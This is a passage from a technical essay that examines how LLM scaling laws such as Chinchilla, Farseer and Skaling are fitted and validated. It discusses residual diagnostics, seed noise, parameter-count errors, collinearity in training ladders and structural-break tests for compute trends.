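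If α₂ is zero, this is an ordinary power law. A positive α₂ bends the power law's straight line on logarithmic axes downwards, so large models improve faster than the power law predicts. The fitted α₂ grows with p. In 1,500 bootstrap refits, α₂ was almost uncorrelated with the other parameters, so together they probably can't produce the same curvature.

A wrong value for the irreducible loss, E, can also bend such a line. The researchers couldn't estimate E separately because even their largest models had losses far above it, so they fixed it at 1.55 for every p. If faults raise the true E, holding it constant would flatten the line at large sizes. They found the opposite bend, so the fixed value probably doesn't explain it.

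The choice of training settings is a more serious worry. The researchers used plain settings because better tuning slightly improved the large models but introduced systematic deviations from the usual scaling laws. The right formula therefore depends partly on the training settings.

The paper reports no test on held-out runs. The parabola also can't hold for arbitrarily large models, because a large enough model on faulty hardware would then beat one of the same size on perfect hardware. The researchers include a correction for very large models, but it is indistinguishable from zero in their data. They estimate that an experiment near 100 billion parameters would take about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), more than any university could afford.

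### An interaction between size and data

The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for model size and data, so it implies that going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. *Predictable Scale* checked this by measuring loss, in bits per character, for about 1,000 trained models whose sizes and token counts rise in steps of √2. For each model size N, the researchers subtracted the loss at √2·D tokens from the loss at D tokens. The subtraction removes E and the size term, so under the Chinchilla formula the difference would depend only on D, but the measured difference also depended on N.

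They proposed the Farseer law:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^(A(N))

U, B and A are each the exponential of a power of N, with three parameters each, so the law has nine parameters. The loss still falls as a power law in D, but the coefficient and exponent of that power law change with model size.

To check the data term, the researchers subtracted it from every measured loss and compared the remainder with the average for the same model size. The differences had to be white noise, and the researchers concluded from a plot, without a formal test, that they nearly were. The plot only partly supports this, because the scatter shrinks from about 0.002 for the smallest models to 0.0004 for the largest, whereas white noise has constant variance. A Breusch-Pagan test would probably reject equal variance. The check also can't reveal a mistake in U(N), because subtracting each size's average removes any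 error that is the same at every data budget. The researchers fitted U(N) separately, with a relative error of 0.09%.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's residuals form a saddle over the grid of model sizes (N) and token counts (D). The errors are small in the middle and reach several percent in the corners, with opposite signs in adjacent corners. A missing interaction between N and D produces this shape. A residual that depends on the product of log N and log D, each measured from the middle of the grid, has one sign where both are large or both are small, and the other sign where one is large and the other is small.

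A direct formal test would be to add that product to the regression and check whether its coefficient is zero. Videau and colleagues instead estimated the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. This derivative is zero in any formula that only adds a size term to a data term. Their estimates, from polynomials fitted to neighbouring runs, were non-zero across the grid and mostly negative. A negative value means larger models gain more from extra data.

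They also report that the mixed derivative shrinks as a power law, with exponents of about −1.1 in both N and D. This is weak evidence of an interaction. The mixed derivative equals the derivative in log N and log D divided by ND, so if the logarithmic derivative were pure noise of constant size, the exponents would be −1. The mixed derivative's negative sign is better evidence, since noise alone would probably give positive and negative values about equally often.

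The Skaling law needs only one parameter more than Chinchilla's formula:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, and its mixed derivative is negative when k is between 0 and 1. The fitted k was 0.41 on the Farseer project's runs and 0.31 on Meta's own grid of 134 runs. Adding a product term, G/(N^μ·D^ν), to the Chinchilla formula instead works less well because a negative mixed derivative requires a negative G, and the fitted formula could then predict that a larger model has a higher loss when data are scarce.

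Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) independently found the same saddle in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. They trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and kept the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count. The Chinchilla residuals rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones. They too judged the pattern from a plot, but they also estimated k at 0.41 with a bootstrap standard error of 0.033, about 18 standard errors below 1. That comes close to a formal test of the additive formula, although the standard error depends on how independent the runs are.

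### Do the new formulas predict better?

Ajroldi and colleagues kept their 1.7-billion-parameter models out of the fit. On those models, the root-mean-square error was 0.0174 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 with the Skaling law.

Videau and colleagues compared three formulas by fitting them to the same runs with the same optimiser and measuring the average percentage error on held-out runs. Their third dataset is the 245 Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI recovered.

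| Held-out runs | Chinchilla | Farseer | Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farseer project:* inside the grid | 0.77% | 1.73% | 0.41% |
| larger models | 1.48% | 2.37% | 0.47% |
| more data | 1.98% | 4.13% | 0.88% |
| far outside the grid (7 runs) | 2.46% | 2.43% | 2.31% |
| *Meta:* inside the grid | 0.81% | 1.66% | 0.33% |
| larger models | 0.83% | 0.90% | 0.39% |
| more data | 1.44% | 4.45% | 0.58% |
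| far outside the grid (3 runs) | 5.17% | 3.98% | 0.70% |
| *Original Chinchilla runs:* inside the data | 0.63% | 1.27% | 0.61% |
| larger models | 1.16% | 1.23% | 1.28% |
| more data | 0.63% | 1.12% | 0.51% |

On the first two datasets, the Skaling law cuts the error roughly in half or more for somewhat larger models and somewhat more data. Results far outside the grid, which matter most for forecasting, are mixed. The error falls by a factor of seven on Meta's three runs but barely changes on the Farseer project's seven runs. R² did not indicate any of this, since the Chinchilla formula's values inside the two grids were 0.995 and 0.992.

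The error caused by a missing interaction also depends on which runs are fitted. In one experiment, Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas only to low-compute runs along two edges of the grid: small models with every amount of data, and every model size with small amounts of data. The Chinchilla formula's error on Meta's three distant runs then rose from 5.17% to 14.63%, while the Skaling law's rose from 0.70% to 1.15%.

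In another, they held out the most expensive Farseer runs at each of 14 fixed ratios of tokens to parameters. The average error was 2.34% for the Chinchilla formula, 0.60% for the Skaling law, and 0.99% for a plain power law in compute fitted separately at each ratio. At ratios of 10 to 40, a range that includes the usual recommendation, the power law had a slightly lower error than the Skaling law, at 0.77% against 0.88%. An analyst who only wants to extrapolate one recipe at one ratio may therefore not need the interaction.

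The new formula brings almost no benefit on the original Chinchilla runs, where the fitted k is 0.77, much closer to 1. Videau and colleagues think differences in tuning explain part of this, since a badly tuned grid can weaken or distort the apparent interaction. That possibility also makes me less sure about Epoch AI's five outliers.

These residuals lie in the corner where an interaction between model size and data would raise the loss above the additive formula's prediction. But if an interaction were their main cause, the Skaling law should have improved this fit more than it did.

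The Farseer law does badly in this table, but *Predictable Scale* reports that it predicts loss better than the Chinchilla formula. On six runs outside its grid, the average error was 0.50% for the Farseer law and 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. On the largest, a model with 25.1 billion parameters, the Farseer law was off by 0.47%. The two papers roughly agree on the Chinchilla formula's error, so they disagree mostly about how to fit the Farseer law's nine parameters. As with Chinchilla, the fitting procedure can matter as much as the formula. The Farseer team fits its law in stages, using differences between neighbouring data budgets, while Videau and colleagues fitted all nine parameters at once. When they tried the staged procedure under their cross-validation, it was clearly better only for runs with more data, where it matched the Skaling law.

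The better fits have not settled how to divide compute between model size and data. On the Farseer project's runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows under the Skaling law but rises under the Farseer law. At 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula fitted to those runs gives a best ratio of about 380, and the Skaling law gives 20 to 40. On Meta's own runs, however, the best ratio under the Skaling law rises with compute.

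The irreducible loss, E, is just as uncertain. Switching from the Chinchilla formula to the Skaling law lowers the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer runs and from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's. A lower k makes the loss level off more slowly, much as a lower E would let it fall further. No run is large enough to distinguish these effects, so Videau and colleagues do not conclude that loss can fall almost to zero.

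### Looped models: one formula for four architectures

A looped language model runs the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that ran the block once, twice, four times or eight times. They shortened the block as the number of loops r went up, so that every model of a given width did about the same work per token. Then they fitted one formula to all 116 runs:

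L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once counts the parameters outside the loop and N_rec those inside it. A φ of 1 means that looping a block r times is as good as having r separate blocks, while a φ of 0 means that the extra loops achieve nothing. The estimate of φ was 0.46, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

A shared formula could fit one architecture at the expense of another, so the team reports residuals for each separately. The root-mean-square residual was between 0.009 and 0.011 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) for all four. An average can't exceed the root mean square, so the formula is off by at most about 0.011 nats on average for any architecture. The differences it has to capture are larger, since the looped models' best losses are 0.03 to 0.12 nats higher than the ordinary model's.

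R² is a poor guide here too, because the runs span a wide range of compute. It is 0.997 with φ free, 0.986 with φ fixed at 0 and 0.955 with φ fixed at 1, but the fit with φ fixed at 1 leaves 16 times as much of the variation unexplained as the fit with φ free.

The residuals were more informative when the team changed the training method. To save compute, many developers of looped models send the learning signal back through only the last few loops. With that shortcut, φ fell to 0.38 and the models with two loops had the largest residuals. A plausible cause is that only one pass through the block receives a direct learning signal in those models. Leaving out the two-loop models raised R² from 0.983 to 0.996 but changed φ, the estimate of interest, only from 0.38 to 0.37.

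Schwethelm and colleagues report no formal test for patterns in the residuals. Their bootstrap rules out the two simpler formulas, since no resample gave a φ of 0 or 1. They also trained an ordinary model and a four-loop model with about 20 times the compute of their largest earlier runs. The looped model's loss was 0.061 nats higher, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 seen before. This result supports the gap they found between the architectures, but it doesn't test the losses that the formula predicts.

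### Vision-language models: a drift that may be an artefact

In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of questions about images that each of 26 vision-language models got wrong. They varied the image size, which changes the number of visual tokens R that a model receives. They then fitted a Chinchilla-type formula, with R in place of training data, to 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size. The parameters differ between 20 groups, one for each pairing of a model series with a benchmark.

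The fit had an R² of 0.898, and its residuals averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.041. But when the researchers sorted the 650 results into five bins by observed error, the mean residual rose from −0.037 in the lowest bin to +0.014 in the highest. At first sight, the formula seems to overestimate low error rates and underestimate high ones.

However, residuals drift upwards against the observed value even when the formula is right. A model that does well on a benchmark by chance lands in a low bin and has a negative residual for the same reason. In a least-squares fit, the slope of the residuals against the observed values is 1 − R², which is about 0.10 here. If the bins hold equal numbers of results and the error rates are roughly normal, this effect alone would produce a drift of about 0.037, or roughly 70% of the reported 0.051. With bins of equal width, the effect could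 account for the entire drift. Plotting the residuals against the fitted values would avoid the problem.

Zhao and colleagues compared their formula with several alternatives, using the sum of squared residuals and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter and is better when lower. A formula that multiplies the size and token terms had a 53% larger sum of squares than theirs. One with an additional interaction term had a 3% smaller sum, 1.182 instead of 1.221, but it had 21 more parameters and its BIC was 115 higher.

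That interaction term could only be positive, so it could not represent the negative interaction that Videau and colleagues found in language-model loss. Another candidate, which lets the scarcer resource dominate the error, can represent a negative interaction, but it did not reduce the sum of squares either. Interactions found in training loss may therefore not appear in error rates on image questions.

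To test whether their law picks good configurations, Zhao and colleagues held out model sizes and image sizes, and on average the law picked the best available configuration. They compared the rival formulas only on data used in the fit, so it is still unknown whether the simpler formula also better predicts the error of unseen models.

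## Do training runs satisfy the assumptions of the regressions?

Every test described so far checks for patterns that a wrong formula would leave in the residuals. Training can also produce such patterns, for example when several data points come from one run. The meaning of a failed test therefore depends on how the data were produced, and planned runs differ greatly in this respect from models released by different developers.

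### Data points that share a history

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. A run with 100 checkpoints gives 100 losses, but they all depend on the same initial weights and the same order of training text. If something goes slightly wrong early in the run, it probably affects the later checkpoints too. If the errors of those 100 checkpoints had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, their average would estimate the run's level of loss about as precisely as 1.1 independent losses would.

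Laboratories use checkpoints anyway, because they cost almost nothing. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected losses for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Laws fitted with intermediate checkpoints predicted the largest model of a family substantially better than laws fitted only to final losses. Checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens were an exception. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the prediction error was above 15% with them and between 4% and 10% without them. When Li and colleagues refitted their own models, mid-training checkpoints sometimes made the fit steadier, but the effect depended on their other choices.

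Including checkpoints in a fit can improve its predictions even though it makes the textbook standard errors too small. Readers often can't tell how serious the problem is, because only 29 of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues report which checkpoints they used.

In some designs, the overlap between training runs is less obvious. Ajroldi and colleagues trained each model at a constant learning rate and, for each token budget, branched off a final phase in which the learning rate falls. The 6-billion-token run branches off at 4.8 billion tokens, so the first 80% of its training is also the first 40% of the 12-billion-token run with the same settings.

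*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) measures the variation between such branches. It took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished the training three times, each time on different text. The average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across the three runs. The paper treats this as evidence that the average is a stable metric, but three runs repeated from the start could have differed more.

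*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) takes losses for several compute budgets from each training run. To estimate the uncertainty of the best model size at each budget, it adds independent noise to every loss. But losses at neighbouring budgets come from the same runs, so the errors in neighbouring estimates are probably correlated. The paper also sets a minimum uncertainty for each estimate, which may compensate for this correlation.

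Even separate runs usually share code, and often the order of the data. Ajroldi and colleagues used one data stream by default, and one random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Sharing the data order seems to create little dependence between runs' errors, because varying either the initial weights or the data order alone seems to produce most of the variation in loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of models with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances had added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. With five runs per condition, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third.

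An error that raises every loss by the same amount, such as a flaw in the shared evaluation code, increases the estimate of the irreducible loss E and does not show up in the residuals.

Released models share much more. OpenAI made 13 of the 17 record-setting models in the ECI series, and some of them, such as o3 and o3-pro, are versions of one system. A constant advantage for one company has little effect on the estimated slope if that company appears throughout the series. It makes the slope too steep if the company enters late, and too flat if it leaves early.

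### How much does a repeated run differ?

Few laboratories repeat a run just to measure the noise, and those that do use small models.

| Source | Runs | Standard deviation of loss between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens, 5 seeds | 0.0027 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens, 5 seeds | 0.0082 |
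| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb text | small models, 20 tokens per parameter, 7 seeds | 0.05 at losses above 7, falling to 0.002 below 3 |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | small models, 7 seeds | 0.1 at losses above 6, falling to 0.01 below 3 |

Porian and colleagues give these values as a rule of thumb based on their measurements. On RefinedWeb, the standard deviation falls from 0.05 at a loss of 7 to 0.002 at a loss of 3. That is a factor of 25, so the variance falls by a factor of 625. Taking logarithms only partly corrects this, because the standard deviation still falls from 0.7% of the loss to 0.07%. The large values come from early in training, though, so unequal variance is a much milder problem in a fit to the final losses of well-trained models.

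The noise also depends on the training settings. Ajroldi and colleagues found up to three times as much variation between seeds when the learning rate was high or the batches were small. Part of the variation that remained in their tuned runs came from the finite size of the validation text, which contributed a standard deviation of about 0.0006. This contribution shrank for larger models.

Indirect evidence suggests that the noise might keep falling in models with billions of parameters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, while those of the smaller models never did. This evidence is indirect because two models can make different predictions and still have the same average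 loss.

Outliers are another concern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs stood out. Choshen and colleagues suspect that some larger models are outliers too, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Including such models can make a fit worse, and cross-validation within the family did not identify them.

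Choshen and colleagues put the variation between seeds at up to 4% of the loss, which seems much larger than the variation in the table. For the model that Ajroldi and colleagues repeated, the standard deviation is 0.0027, or about 0.09% of the loss. The 4% is an upper limit drawn from earlier work on many kinds of model, whereas the 0.09% comes from one tuned recipe. A residual of 1% would be unremarkable if seeds can change the loss by 4%, but it would be 11 standard deviations if the 0.09% applies. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a carefully tuned ladder of one architecture.

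It also suggests that most of the residual in such a ladder comes from the formula, its estimated parameters and imperfect tuning rather than from noise. If seed noise were as large for the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter models as at 50 million parameters, it would account for 2% of the Chinchilla formula's mean squared error on them and 23% of the Skaling law's. Errors from the other sources vary smoothly with N and D, so neighbouring runs share them. Correlated residuals in a ladder of separate runs are therefore fairly good evidence of mis-specification.

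Repeating runs with different seeds would make this comparison more precise. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) splits the variance of loss into the variance of the average loss across scales and the average variance across seeds. Splitting the variance of the residuals the same way would separate misfit from seed noise.

Benchmark scores are noisier than losses. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was the same in every run. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable. Averaging over benchmarks reduces the noise, but a released model is usually a single run, so outsiders can't measure its seed variance. Equal variance is implausible for an index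 such as the ECI, because scores based on few benchmarks are less precise than scores based on many.

### Errors in the inputs

In a planned run, the experimenter knows N and D, or can at least count them. But Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla study were ambiguous. When they recalculated the sizes of all 50 listed models from the published architectures, the results from a standard formula differed from every reported count, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Changing one coefficient in the formula reproduced 44 of the 50 counts.

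The ambiguity mattered little, because all three sets of counts gave similar scaling laws and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose and refitted the law.

| Distortion of N | Range tested | Fitted exponent α | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a constant | 0.001 to 1,000 | almost unchanged | shifts, but stays constant as compute grows |
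| Add or subtract a constant | 4 to 40 million parameters | 0.199 to 0.481 | rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes, by raising N to a power s | s from 0.32 to 3.2 | proportional to 1/s | falls or rises with compute |
| Random log-normal noise | increasing strength | slightly lower | higher and less certain |

The conclusion that Chinchilla's main results withstand sizable perturbations is fair for errors that affect all models alike. An error that changes with model size is more dangerous because it changes the exponent and therefore the extrapolation.

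Residuals can't reveal some of these errors. If the recorded size is Ñ = cN^s, then A/N^α equals A′/Ñ^(α/s) exactly, for a suitable constant A′. A fit to the recorded sizes therefore has the same residual at every point as a fit to the true sizes, but its exponent is α/s instead of α. If the recorded size is instead off by an added constant, changing A and α can't fully compensate, so some curvature remains in the residuals.

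Size-dependent errors occur in practice. Kaplan and colleagues' influential 2020 scaling study left the output layer out of its parameter counts. Porian and colleagues show that this omission lowers the count by 93.5% for one of their models, from 5.2 million to 0.3 million, but by only 8.4% for a model with 902 million parameters. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, including those parameters raised the fitted exponent from 0.072 to 0.152. Fifteen of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed do not explain how parameters or compute were counted.

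For closed models, outsiders have to estimate compute from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. Suppose that an analyst regresses a capability score on log compute. The true slope is b, and each recorded log compute equals the true value plus an independent error. In a large sample, the fitted slope is

b · σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + σ²(u))

where σ²(x) is the variance of true log compute and σ²(u) the variance of the recording errors. The errors spread the points out horizontally without changing their scores. The model with the highest recorded compute, for example, probably has an estimate that is too high, so its score is lower than one would expect from that much compute. At the low end the opposite happens, and the line flattens.

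A typical error of a factor of three in compute is a standard deviation of 0.48 in base-10 logarithms. With that error, the estimated slope is 19% too low if true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and 48% too low if the analyst keeps only frontier models and the standard deviation falls to half an order of magnitude. Chinchilla's largest model was almost 400 times the size of its smallest, which helps to explain why random noise in N had so little effect there.

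Random errors in compute flatten the slope only when compute is the regressor. In a regression of log compute on release date, they add scatter but don't bias the slope. Release dates are public, but a model may have finished training months earlier. The dates in the ECI series have a standard deviation of about 10 months, so a random delay with a standard deviation of two months would flatten the slope of that series by about 4%.

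### What else changes with scale?

An omitted variable biases a slope if it affects the outcome and changes with the regressor. Tuning is the most likely omitted variable in planned runs. Ajroldi and colleagues estimate that the best learning rate falls as N^(−0.417), so it drops by a factor of about 4.5 between their smallest and largest models. A laboratory that uses one learning rate for every model size therefore trains some sizes better than others.

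Li and colleagues simulated this mistake by fitting scaling laws to models that all used the same learning rate, and comparing the results with fits to models that used the best rate for each N and D. The results varied greatly. The lowest fitting error came from a fixed rate of 0.001, which was the best rate for their billion-parameter models but a quarter of the best rate for their smallest ones. A lower fitting error therefore did not indicate a better experiment.

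Checkpoints add another omitted variable, the learning-rate schedule. Loss drops when the learning rate decays at the end of training, and a checkpoint saved before the decay doesn't reflect that drop. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the drop is larger for larger models and tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a law fitted to checkpoints from before the decay will probably understate the gains from scale. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible, but prediction errors of several percent are too large to confirm that.

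For released models, the obvious omitted variables are the quality of algorithms and data. In an invented example, a capability score equals k times the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency, where compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Regressing the score on log compute alone gives a slope of k·(1 + log 3/log 4), or 1.79k. The residuals show no pattern because both quantities grow at constant rates. But a developer who used ten times the compute with unchanged methods would get only 56% of the gain the line predicts.

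Regressing the score on release date avoids this error because it does not separate the causes of progress. The slope correctly summarises past progress from all sources, and the forecast assumes that their combined pace will continue.

Developers may differ in their slopes as well as their levels. *AI Cartography* (2026) estimated how scaling slopes vary with the benchmark, the contributor, the deployment and the architecture. The standard deviation of the slopes was 94.4% of the average slope. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven is negative. A single line fitted to such data describes an average that may not match any particular developer.

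Choshen and colleagues also found large differences between model families in all five scaling-law parameters. Borrowing the size parameters from another family still gave accurate predictions for some models, such as a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose loss it predicted from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one with an error below 1%. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the errors were 15% to 37%, depending on which smaller model they started from.

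### When data grow in step with model size

Many laboratories train every model in a ladder on the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. This is sensible for comparing models but bad for estimating a scaling law with separate terms for size and data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. Substituting D = kN into the Chinchilla formula gives

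L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β)

If α equals β, the last two terms merge into ψ·N^(−α), where ψ = A + B·k^(−α). The data determine ψ, but every pair of A and B with the same ψ fits equally well.

For example, suppose both exponents are 0.3 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. One analyst estimates A = 300 and B = 737, and another estimates A = 500 and B = 246. Both pairs give ψ = 600, so the analysts' predictions and residuals are identical at that ratio, and no test on those residuals could show which analyst is right. But for a billion-parameter model trained on 400 tokens per parameter, the first analyst predicts a loss of E + 0.84 and the second predicts E + 1.08.

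In practice, the exponents are often close but seldom exactly equal. Chinchilla's published values, 0.34 and 0.28, differ by ε = 0.06. Over a 15-fold range of model sizes, N^0.06 changes by only 18%, and nothing else distinguishes the two terms.

The condition number measures how severe this is. To estimate A and B, least squares inverts a matrix built from the derivatives of the loss with respect to A and B, which are N^(−α) and k^(−β)·N^(−β). The condition number is the ratio of that matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which equals the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B divided by the variance of the best-determined one.

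The derivative for B is a constant times the derivative for A times N^ε or N^(−ε), where ε is the gap between the exponents. When ε is small, N^ε is approximately 1 + ε·log N, so the derivative for B is a multiple of the derivative for A plus a remainder proportional to ε. The smallest eigenvalue depends on the square of that remainder, so it shrinks as ε² and the condition number grows as 1/ε². With Chinchilla's exponents and the 14 model sizes that Kricheli and colleagues used, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000.

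They tested the consequences on about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters, using five text collections and four scaling laws. One design used 12 token-to-parameter ratios between 1 and 5, which form a narrow fan of lines in the plane of N and D. The other crossed ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data. They used the fits from each design to predict the same held-out models.

| | Narrow fan | Crossed grid |
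|---|---|---|
| R² on the runs used in the fit | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Root-mean-square error on held-out runs | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The narrow fan gave a closer fit to its own data than the crossed grid did, but worse predictions. The grid predicted more accurately in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, with 98.7% away from the fan and 72.1% along it. On Wikipedia text, the estimated best model size grew with compute C as C^0.36 for the fan and C^0.68 for the grid.

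These percentages somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because the 1,500 comparisons repeat the curve fitting with different random starts but reuse the same trained models. Poor conditioning also doesn't explain every failure. In the case with the widest gap, Kricheli and colleagues attribute the fan's error to bias in the fitted law. In a preliminary experiment with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, which is closer to normal practice, the grid did better in only 19 of 30 comparisons. On ten public collections of training runs, well-spread subsets did better than fan-shaped ones in only half of the comparisons. The algebra for a single ratio holds, but it is still unclear how much harm a narrow range of ratios does at practical scales.

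Kricheli and colleagues could check 24 published designs against their target of a condition number below 100. Thirteen failed, most by less than a factor of four. Chinchilla's runs passed comfortably because they range from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. A new ladder of 20 runs split evenly between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter would also pass.

A similar problem affects trends over time if an analyst regresses a score on both compute and release date. Compute has grown fairly steadily, so the analyst can barely separate its effect from the effects of everything else that improved over the same years.

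### Why record-setters have dependent errors

To track the frontier, analysts often keep only the models that beat every earlier score. This selection creates serial correlation even if the models' errors are independent.

In a simple example, developers release models at regular intervals, and the underlying trend rises by one point per model. Each model independently has an equal chance of scoring 2 points above the trend (lucky) or 2 points below it (unlucky). After a lucky model sets a record, the next four models can beat it only if they are lucky too, because the trend must rise by more than 4 points before an unlucky model can beat it. The next record-setter is therefore unlucky only if the next five models are all unlucky, which has a probability of 1 in 32.

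The next record-setter is lucky 97% of the time after a lucky one but 50% of the time after an unlucky one, because the very next model then always sets a new record and has an even chance of being lucky. The errors of successive record-setters therefore have a correlation of 0.47, although the errors of successive models are uncorrelated. Over a long series, 94% of record-setters are lucky, compared with half of all models.

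In the ECI series without GPT-4, the correlation between neighbouring residuals was 0.50. Selection could explain some of that, but the example doesn't show how much, because the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the progress between releases. If the trend rose by more than 4 points per model, every model would set a record and the correlation would vanish.

Selection also links the errors to the regressor. In the example, the next record comes one model after an unlucky record-setter and almost two models after a lucky one, so the dates in the series depend on the errors. If developers release more models each year, each record-setter is selected from a larger group and tends to be luckier, which makes the fitted slope too steep. Selection has a milder effect on planned runs when researchers train each size with many settings and keep the lowest loss, as Ajroldi and colleagues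 did. The losses are then slightly too low, but if the bias is similar at every size, it only lowers the estimate of E.

### Verdicts

In planned runs, an experimenter can fix most violations of the regression assumptions by tuning hyperparameters at every model size, varying the ratio of data to parameters, and repeating some runs with different seeds. An analyst working with released models can choose which ones to include but cannot produce the missing runs.

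| Assumption | Loss in planned runs | Compute against release date | Capability score against release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Roughly holds for separate runs; fails for checkpoints and branches | Doubtful, because models share developers | Fails for record-setters; doubtful for other models |
| Equal variance | Roughly holds for final losses of tuned models; fails early in training | Probably fails, because some estimates are much rougher than others | Probably fails, because benchmark coverage differs |
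| Normal errors | Doubtful, because of outlier runs | Unknown | Fails for record-setters, which are mostly lucky |
| Accurate regressors | Holds if the counting rule suits every size | Nearly holds for dates | Nearly holds for dates; fails if estimated compute replaces them |
| No omitted variable tied to the regressor | Holds only if tuning is equally good at every size | Fails as an account of causes; acceptable as a summary of the past | Fails as an account of causes; acceptable as a summary of the past |
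| Regressors that vary separately | Fails at a single ratio of tokens to parameters; holds on a wide grid | Does not arise with date alone | Fails if compute and date are both regressors |

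## Has the rate of progress changed, and can a break test show it?

A straight-line trend also assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate changed partway through the data, the series has a structural break, and a single line averages the old and new rates.

Training compute is a cautionary case. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues that put the doubling time at roughly six months. Later models fit the slower rate much better. The data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include estimates of 3.1×10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020) and about 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4 (July 2025), which implies a doubling every 5.8 months. At OpenAI's rate, Grok 4 would have used about 170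 times as much compute.

At least part of the revision probably comes from which models each team counted, rather than from a slowdown. The six-month figure covers the whole deep-learning period, including the years that OpenAI studied. Six years at OpenAI's rate would give 21 doublings, which is more than the 20 that ten years of doubling every six months would give. If both figures described the same models, compute would have had to stop growing after 2018.

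### Testing a date chosen in advance

The Chow test applies when the analyst has a possible break date in mind before looking at the data, for example because a new kind of model came out that day. The null hypothesis is that the same line holds before and after. The analyst fits one line to all n points, then separate lines to the two periods, and computes

F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/k] / [SSE₁/(n − 2k)]

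where SSE₀ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, SSE₁ is the sum around the two separate lines, and k is the number of coefficients per line (two for a straight line). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F has to exceed a threshold, which is 3.81 for 17 models at the 5% level. The test assumes independent errors with the same variance in both periods. A large F can come from a jump in level, a change in slope or both.

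The analyst can get the same F from a single regression by adding a dummy variable, which is 0 before the break date and 1 after it, and the product of that dummy and release date.

Ho and colleagues used a dummy variable to look for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and dropped about 50 so that no paper contributed more than three, since models from the same paper may have correlated errors. They fitted a Chinchilla-type law in which a given model size and amount of data become more effective each year. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

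The researchers used a dummy variable to let the rate of progress differ before and after the start of a cutoff year, and they tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speedup. They also called their approach "statistically under-powered", so it could have missed a smaller change.

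Testing five possible break years also makes one striking result less surprising. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. It is somewhat lower here because the tests share most of their data.

### Testing the best of many dates

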